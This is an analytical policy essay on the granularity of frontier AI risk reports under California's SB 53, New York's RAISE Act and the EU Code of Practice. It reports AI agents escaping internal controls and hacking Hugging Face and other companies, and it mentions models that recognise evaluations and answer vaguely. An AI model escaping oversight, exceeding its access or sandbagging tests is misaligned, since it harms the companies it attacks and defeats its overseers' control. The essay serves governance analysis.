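# How Detailed Should Mandatory Risk Reports from Frontier AI Developers Be?

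## What a risk report contains and how its level of detail varies

In a risk report, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tells a regulator or the public what severe harms the model could cause and how the developer controls them. California, New York and the European Union now require the companies that train the most capable models to write such reports, but in different amounts of detail. California and New York require summaries of risk without the underlying test data, while the EU requires a detailed Model Report, as Kwon and Casper show in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

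A report's granularity is how finely it divides up risk and evidence. The least granular report gives only an aggregate conclusion, such as "risk is low". The most granular report itemises its evidence, giving the separate results, figures and records that support its conclusion.

### Who reports, and why regulators depend on them

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

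Few models exceed either threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three models above 10²⁶ as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. These counts rely on outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI, and the first is probably too low because it includes no models from Anthropic or Google. According to CSIS, the American state laws cover harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU's rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

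Regulators need these companies to report because outsiders see little of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but internal deployment produces no such public information. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. They contrast it with nuclear power in the United States, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

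Firms in other industries have kept such knowledge to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by California's governor, recounts that ExxonMobil researchers modelled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. It also notes that AI developers do not fully understand their own models, so even a risk report that honestly discloses everything they know will have gaps.

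A developer's managers can use a risk report to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A regulator can compare the report with the developer's frontier AI framework, its published plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, to check whether the company followed it. Reports over several years show trends, such as how fast models are catching up with expert biologists, which gives governments time to prepare. Published reports also inform people outside the company and government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models related to chemical and biological weapons, argues that good documentation guards against too much caution as well as too little.

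These uses require different levels of detail. A minister who wants to know whether to worry may need only one line, while an official who suspects that a company skipped a test needs the list of tests.

### Five levels of detail

A hypothetical case shows how much a report can change from one level of detail to the next. A developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do) with 100 questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert biologists average 50 correct answers. The developer decided beforehand that a score above the experts' average would be a reason for concern.

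| Level of detail | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | The model's catastrophic risk is low. |
| Verdict per threat model | Help for a novice making a known pathogen: low. Help for a trained biologist altering one: moderate. Cyberattack: low. |
| Evaluation results | The model answered 38 of 100 laboratory questions correctly; experts averaged 50. |
| Methods and elicitation | The model had its safeguards on, one attempt per question and no tools. It refused 30 questions, which the graders marked as wrong. |
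| Raw transcripts | Every question, every answer and every grade, in full. |

A threat model is one specific route to severe harm. Splitting the overall verdict by threat model reveals a "moderate" rating for the trained biologist that the overall "low" had hidden. The evaluation result then lets the reader compare the verdict with a figure, and 38 against 50 looks reassuring.

The methods make that result much less reassuring. The model attempted only 70 questions and got 38 of them right, which is 54 percent and above the experts' average. (The refused questions may have been harder, so 54 percent could overstate the model's ability.) A malicious user who got around the safeguards would see accuracy closer to 54 percent. The developer put too little work into elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out a model's full ability, for example through better prompts, tools or further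 training. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that a model is safe.

McCaslin and colleagues built their checklist largely around this level of detail. It covers the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test items, how graders scored them, the uncertainty in the score and the people whose results were compared with the model's. Small changes in method can matter a good deal. For example, when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew about the change.

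Transcripts let a reader regrade the test. In the invented case, a biologist reading them might find correct answers that the graders had rejected because the wording differed from the answer key. They might also find places where the model wrote that a question looked like a safety test and then answered vaguely. That would be a sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which a table of scores would not show. The STREAM checklist calls for much less detail than full transcripts, with only one sample question and response for each evaluation.

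Additional detail is of little use unless the developer connects it to a conclusion. If a report includes 100 transcripts but no conclusion, readers have to do the developer's work of interpreting them. STREAM therefore includes an item on whether the developer states an overall conclusion and ties it to the evidence. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence attached.

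### Format, frequency and audience are separate choices

Arguments about detail are often about other matters, such as whether reports should use a standard format, a common layout that makes them comparable. Regulators can standardise a report at any level of detail. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviews that AI developers host, suggests a standard rating system so that readers can compare developers with one another and over time, but such ratings could be uniform and still contain no evidence.

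How often a developer must report is a separate choice from how detailed each report must be. A quarterly report can be one sentence long, and a report published once per model can fill hundreds of pages. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. The two choices together affect how much work reporting takes. The paper relays a suggestion that a report's depth should grow with the increase in capability or risk since the last one, so that a quarter with little change requires little more than a reaffirmation.

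A report's level of detail is most often confused with the question of who gets to read it. Bommasani and colleagues treat what a developer should disclose and to whom as separate questions, and they are already separate in practice. Several developers share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

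Some of the best objections to detail are objections to publishing it. Test questions about pathogens could help people who want to cause harm, and a full description of a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive part out of the public version, show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. This answers most of the security objection, but it helps less if a company fears the regulator's own reaction. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate.

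### Three yardsticks: informativeness, gaming and burden

A risk report is informative to the extent that it would differ between a dangerous model and a safe one. Length is a poor guide to this, because even a forty-page report provides no evidence about a model's safety if the developer would have written the same thing whatever its tests had shown. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the related worry of "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safe because it discloses a great deal or meets formal metrics, while actual safety hardly improves.

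Gaming a report means making it look better without making the model safer. It need not involve a false statement. The simplest form is selective reporting, which means choosing which tests or results to disclose after seeing how they came out. McCaslin and colleagues describe a similar practice, publishing results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes the models appear less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. A developer can also disclose nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which never published an account of what led to the alarming behaviour of its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023.

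Risk reports burden both the people who write them and the people who read them. Writing one takes staff time, computing power for the tests and sometimes the disclosure of trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of reporting on internal use to come at the start, with later reports taking fairly little work for a company that already documents its models, but they did not measure this. Of the fifteen questions they would like developers to answer, they single out four that offer a large benefit for little burden or risk. These include which safeguards are in place and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

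A more detailed report takes more attention to read. A regulator with a small technical staff may have to skip most of a long document, and can easily miss an important result on page 180. Companies also tend to produce their reports on tight commercial schedules, and details written in a hurry contain mistakes that somebody then has to find.

### Why a company might disclose without being told to

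Economists have a well-known argument that a duty to disclose should be unnecessary. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in the same year, showed that a seller who knows the quality of its goods, and can prove it at no cost, will reveal it. In an AI example, ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each knows only its own. If all stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 5.5, so those scoring 6 to 10 gain by publishing. The silent ones now average 3, so those scoring 4 and 5 publish as well. The average of the rest drops to 2, so the developer scoring 3 publishes, and then the one scoring 2 does. Only the lowest scorer is left, and the public can infer its score.

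Economists call this unravelling, and it often fails to happen. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind it, several of which look doubtful for AI. One is that quality lies on a single scale, but a model can be safe with regard to pathogens and dangerous with regard to hacking. Another is that disclosure costs nothing. A third is that sellers know the quality of their products, which frontier developers know only in part. And if some companies have not run a test, a company that ran it and got a bad result can stay silent and appear not to have run it.

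The audience also has to recognise that silence suggests bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts for players who expect to get away with it. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The public gets little such feedback about catastrophic AI risk because catastrophes are rare, so scepticism alone seems unlikely to force developers to disclose bad news.

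That is an argument for a legal duty to disclose, but such duties also have side effects. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work showing that when information is costly to gather, a firm that must disclose everything it finds may look for less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about AI developers, who could avoid examining their own practices too closely so that they have nothing unfavourable to publish. A rule that requires developers to disclose every result is therefore safer if it also specifies which tests they must run. In one of the models that Dranove and Jin review, compulsory disclosure leaves society worse off when companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, which gives some support to the case for short reports.

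A second body of theory concerns how people divide their effort between tasks. Suppose a safety team has 100 hours to split between biological evaluations, whose scores go to the regulator, and an open-ended search for unknown dangers, which produces no score. If the company's standing depends on the scores, searching does nothing to improve it, so the team will tend to shift hours to the evaluations. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes this multitask problem for employers and workers. Its model can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, since a strong reward for the measured task would pull effort away from tasks that nobody can measure.

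Both sides of the argument over detail can cite the pressure that reporting requirements put on safety teams. A long list of required results may lead a safety team to work mainly on producing them, but a short list concentrates the pressure on fewer tests. Neither protects work that yields nothing to report.

### Three small calculations

All the figures below are invented, and the calculations assume independence, meaning that one event or test result does not change the odds of another.

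Two AI models can have almost the same total risk but require quite different responses, and a report can distinguish them by giving a verdict for each threat model, even without test results. For example, one might have four threat models, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of leading to a catastrophe, while the other has one, with a 0.4 percent chance. The first model's total risk is 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.3994 percent, so an overall verdict would be practically identical for both. But a safeguard that halves the risk from one threat model would lower the second model's total to 0.2 percent and the first's only to about 0.35 percent.

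Selective reporting is harder to deal with. Suppose a model is dangerous and each test independently has a 70 percent chance of detecting the danger. A developer that runs five tests and reports whichever one it likes can show a clean result unless all five detect the danger, so its chance of having a clean result to report is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If it must report all five, the chance that every result is clean is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If it must instead name one test in advance and report that result, the chance of a clean report is 30 percent. Much of the damage comes from letting the developer choose after seeing the results, and a regulator can prevent that without requiring a longer report.

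Real tests are rarely independent. Five evaluations that use the same weak elicitation will tend to miss the same things. If their results always agreed, the chance of a clean result would be 30 percent under any of these rules, and reporting four more results would make the report longer without adding information.

Itemising test results can make a safe model look dangerous even when everyone is honest. If a safe model undergoes twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The developer then has to investigate, the regulator has to decide whether to believe the explanation, and newspapers may report the alarm before either has finished. An overall verdict avoids this because the developer has already weighed the stray result against the other nineteen.

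A reader who has all the results can do that weighing too, by acting only on two or more alarms. With five tests, this rule would flag the dangerous model from the previous example 97 percent of the time and a safe one only 2.3 percent of the time. With twenty tests, it would flag a safe model 26 percent of the time, so the number of alarms required has to rise with the number of tests. Somebody also has to set that number before the results come in, because a developer that could set it afterwards would have another way to choose its own verdict.

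## California and New York: summaries written to the developer's own plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves each developer to decide how to judge its own test results. The developer publishes a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, carries it out and publishes summaries of the results. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this wording.

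SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then convened the working group in which Bommasani and colleagues set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, added reporting duties based on those principles to SB 53 in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in 2026.

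### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted law, places the main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that exceed the law's training-compute threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

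A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds itself or require particular tests. The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. The text doesn't prohibit the company from raising a threshold after a model has crossed it, so the commitment is weaker than a rule someone else sets in advance.

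A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can include all this in the system card or model card that many developers already publish with a model.

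The hypothetical developer whose model answered 38 of 100 laboratory questions could satisfy much of this in three sentences, stating that it tested the model for biological risk, that the model stayed below its threshold, and that no outside evaluator took part. The wording does not clearly require it to report the score or to mention that the model refused 30 questions because its safeguards were on.

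Reports on internal deployment go to the state instead of the public. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. SB 53 does not list what the summary should contain, although researchers have proposed contents for such reports. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. OES may forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

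Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no similar rule about keeping the test records a summary is based on.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks this ban, fails to file a required document or departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The smallest companies subject to the penalty have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2 percent.

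### How the bill lost detail

The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required much more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, contains the bill's 8 July version. The committee's second analysis, written under the same title for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cuts that lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents.

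| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", and how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Assessments at release | Results | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside evaluators | Their results, their independence, how much access they had and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent to which they took part |
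| Internal use | Published assessments, on a schedule stated in days | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Reportable loss of control | Causes death, injury or damage to property or money | Causes death or injury |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030, under the committee's July amendments | None |
| Maximum penalty | Unspecified, later $10 million | $1 million |

Some changes made the law stricter. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The July bill required developers to write, implement and publish their safety plans, and the final text also requires them to comply with those plans.

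The audits were the bill's main means of verification. The committee had added them to follow the working group's advice on third-party assessment, and had delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. Without them, the law relies heavily on whistleblowers. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees could tell the Attorney General that a summary omits an alarming result, but only if they recognise the problem and are willing to report it.

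The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because developers' voluntary reports are inconsistent and some are insufficient. SB 53's final wording makes reporting mandatory but leaves its standardisation largely to the companies. The committee noted in both analyses that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

### New York's version

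New York amended its RAISE Act to bring the text closer to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on the amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

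Reports in the two states will contain much the same information. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Gluck, covers SB 53 and the bill that carried New York's amendments. Both states require a framework on the same subjects, but New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" them, while California uses the word "approaches". Gluck suggests that New York's wording might signal a slightly greater expectation of working procedures. The requirements for transparency reports match almost word for word, and neither state requires a particular test.

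New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

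The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. In the bill that Gluck examined, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. Large developers must also share the office's running costs, which gives New York a way to pay people to read the reports. SB 53 contains no such fee.

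New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act lacks California's whistleblower protections, but the department may pass summaries of internal-use risk to other parts of government.

The most important difference for the level of detail may be who can change it. New York's new office has rulemaking authority (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which it could in principle use to specify what an adequate summary contains. SB 53 lets OES issue regulations on which federal incident-reporting rules can substitute for California's, but gives it no comparable power over the contents of a summary. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the companies and models the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them.

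### The first year in California

A developer on the default schedule would have sent OES about three internal-use summaries by early December 2026. These are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how long they are or whether OES has questioned any of them.

Incident reports will produce a little public information. California's register of agency reports lists the first annual OES report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The OES report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and SB 53 does not require it to mention the internal-use summaries.

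How much detail a framework needs is also unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Other such choices include which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined OES.

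Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One specialist can read short summaries from a few developers fairly quickly, but judging whether the tests behind those summaries were any good takes expertise in biology, hacking and AI, as well as access to the tests.

### The case for summaries

The science of AI testing is young, so a legislature that requires particular test results now may require the wrong ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates, since acting early can entrench ineffective policies but waiting can leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions while the law produces evidence for later legislation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends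 mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules.

This flexibility is useful when tests become outdated. Suppose a law had listed ten tests in 2025, and by 2027 every new model got nearly full marks on eight of them. Safety teams would still have to run and report all ten until the legislature amended the list. Under SB 53, a company can replace an outdated test as soon as it has a better one, and readers can see in its framework how it now assesses risk.

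Summaries also take little work to produce. Major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged, and a company can reuse its system card as its transparency report. A short document also saves time for the safety team and for a small state office.

Brevity also protects sensitive details. The legislature made reports to OES confidential, reasoning that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A company may also be more candid about its weaknesses if it does not have to publish them.

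Finally, a developer must still tell the truth in a short summary. If it publishes "we test every model for biological risk before release" and then skips the test, it has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. SB 53 makes these previously voluntary promises binding without requiring officials to know in advance which ones are worth making.

### Why a summary is hard to compare or disprove

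Two truthful summaries can give opposite impressions of the same test score. For example, two developers might use the same 100-question laboratory test, on which experts average 50. The first treats a score above 50 as a reason for concern, while the second sets its threshold at 75. If each developer's model scores 60, the first developer reports a concern in its summary and the second reports none. Their frameworks might reveal the two thresholds, but SB 53 does not require developers to state them as numbers.

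The same freedom makes a summary hard to disprove. An official can check the statement "the model answered 38 of 100 questions correctly" against the test records, but a developer can defend "we judge the risk to be low" as a reasonable opinion held in good faith. The ban on false statements therefore works best on detailed reports, so it is a weaker argument for short ones.

The duty to follow one's own framework creates a similar problem, because a more precise plan gives a developer more ways to violate it. A developer that promises to run five named tests before each release risks a penalty whenever it skips one, but it would risk very little if it promised only "appropriate testing". A cautious lawyer would therefore advise writing a vague plan.

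Penalties also depend on someone discovering the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the Attorney General caught one false statement in ten and won the maximum penalty each time, the expected penalty would be $100,000 per false statement. Bad publicity could cost a company much more, but only if the public learned of the false statement.

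Some of these objections could be met without longer public reports. Requiring developers to state their thresholds as numbers, and to wait a set period before any change takes effect, would add little burden and make summaries easier to compare. Companies could still choose their own tests.

California already has a confidential channel to OES but requires developers to send only a summary through it. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, more detail would do the most good and the least harm here, provided OES had the staff to use it.

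### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reporting rules did not require this announcement. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in American law to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

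SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which it recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

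A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage falls outside the first three. It may or may not fall under the fourth, which excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents had escaped from testing, but a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the company would have to file a report only if it decided that its agents had deceived it, rather than merely got past a barrier, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

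Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called the omission a mistake. The case for coverage would have been much stronger under the July 2025 version of the bill, which counted loss of control that caused property damage or financial loss. Lawmakers removed this wording two months later.

The incident never reached the point where a report was due, so more detailed incident reports would not have helped. Even when an incident qualifies, California requires only the date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

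SB 53's other reports would probably have added little either. A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders for purposes other than testing. A developer could therefore leave an escape by an unreleased model unmentioned until it released the model, if it ever did. The internal-use summary is a better fit, because frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. But OES might not receive the summary for up to three months, and the law does not require it to list incidents.

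A summary written before July might honestly have rated the risk "low" if OpenAI did not know that its agents could escape. A detailed account of how the company isolated its tests might have let an outside expert spot the weakness. This is a reason to describe safeguards as well as results, though it assumes that OES had such an expert. No report can include what the developer has not noticed, and in some cases agents worked undetected for months to hack other companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

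Voluntary disclosure may not have given the full picture. Defenders of light rules can cite OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in and Anthropic's report that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. But Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used his office's older powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can obtain records far more detailed than any summary, but an official must first know there is something to ask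 about.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's executive order of 18 September then commissioned advice on two of the law's weak points. The advice was to cover whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the recent losses of control, and whether independent organisations should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

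The resulting recommendations would give developers much less control over their plans. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident. Newsom leaves office before any of this can become law, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York's act takes effect that same month, and its reports are still modelled on the version of SB 53 that California may soon replace.

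## The European Union: every relevant test result

The European Union asks frontier developers for their test results as well as their conclusions. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice, because the law behind it is short.

### A short article and a long code

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.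 The article contains little about what a report on these measures should include.

The Code of Practice supplies that detail. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and published the result in July 2025. Only the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

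A developer that signs the Code can demonstrate compliance by following it, which the Commission expects to take less paperwork than any other route. But adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the chapter's opening objectives (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), so the Commission could still take enforcement action against a developer that had filed every document.

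*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

*Article 55* requires a developer that has not signed the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The Commission also draws on the Code in that decision, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. So Meta can organise its evidence differently, but it would probably struggle to justify giving the Commission much less.

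### Inside the Model Report

The chapter's main reporting duty is to submit a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Suppose the hypothetical developer whose model answered 38 of 100 laboratory questions signs the Code. Its original test would not be enough, because signatories must put as much work into elicitation as a realistic malicious user could. The developer repeats the test with the safeguards off, and the model now answers 48 questions correctly. Parts of its Model Report might look like this:

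| Part of the Code | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description and use | We sell the model as a general assistant. Our own staff also use it to write test questions for later models. |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | The risk is acceptable because the model scores below expert biologists. This may no longer hold if we connect it to laboratory-planning software. |
| 7.3 Evidence | With safeguards on, the model answered 38 of 100 questions correctly and refused 30. With safeguards off, it answered 48. Experts averaged 50. Five random answers from each run are attached. |
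| 7.4 External reports | An outside laboratory repeated the test. Its report is attached. |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Our new training method makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. |
| 7.6 Updates | We added a search tool in May, repeated the tests and revised our risk estimate. |

Measure 7.1 requires a description that outlines the model's design, training and data. Figures on training compute go into separate documentation. The description must also include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and the topics on which the developer wants the model to refuse requests. It also covers the model's use in building, overseeing or testing other models, which gives the AI Office some view of internal deployment. But a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer that used a model only internally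 would never have to submit one for it.

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail its claim that the risk is acceptable, much as it would in a safety case. It must explain how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, which makes an old verdict harder to defend after circumstances change. In the example, the developer has to revisit its report if it connects the model to laboratory-planning software. A cautious company could still choose conditions that it considers very unlikely.

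Measure 7.3 covers most of the itemised evidence. A signatory must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and across model versions and test conditions. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so a developer that published only the reassuring 38 would be leaving out a required figure.

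The same measure covers safeguards and their limits. For example, a developer that trains a model on examples of bad behaviour should disclose that this can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Developers must also describe their security measures and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. The report must describe how much access and other resources the evaluators had, because an outside laboratory that found nothing in two days may have had too little time.

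Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model qualifies for an exemption or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator or justify not having one.

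Measure 7.5 concerns discoveries that affect more than one company's model, such as more efficient designs, or techniques that make it easier to spread a training run across many sites. Regulators can use this information to anticipate risks from other developers, but it is also among the most commercially valuable in the report.

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the report when something materially undermines the report's justification. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool or a better test that shows the old one was inaccurate. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

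The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions except those that national security law requires (Measure 7.7). The model can go on sale without the Office's approval. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with the justification and the wider changes. The regulator may therefore have a detailed argument without the supporting test results for about three weeks after a release.

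### Five random transcripts

The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to report an accurate score alongside unrepresentative transcripts, which a rule about scores alone would allow.

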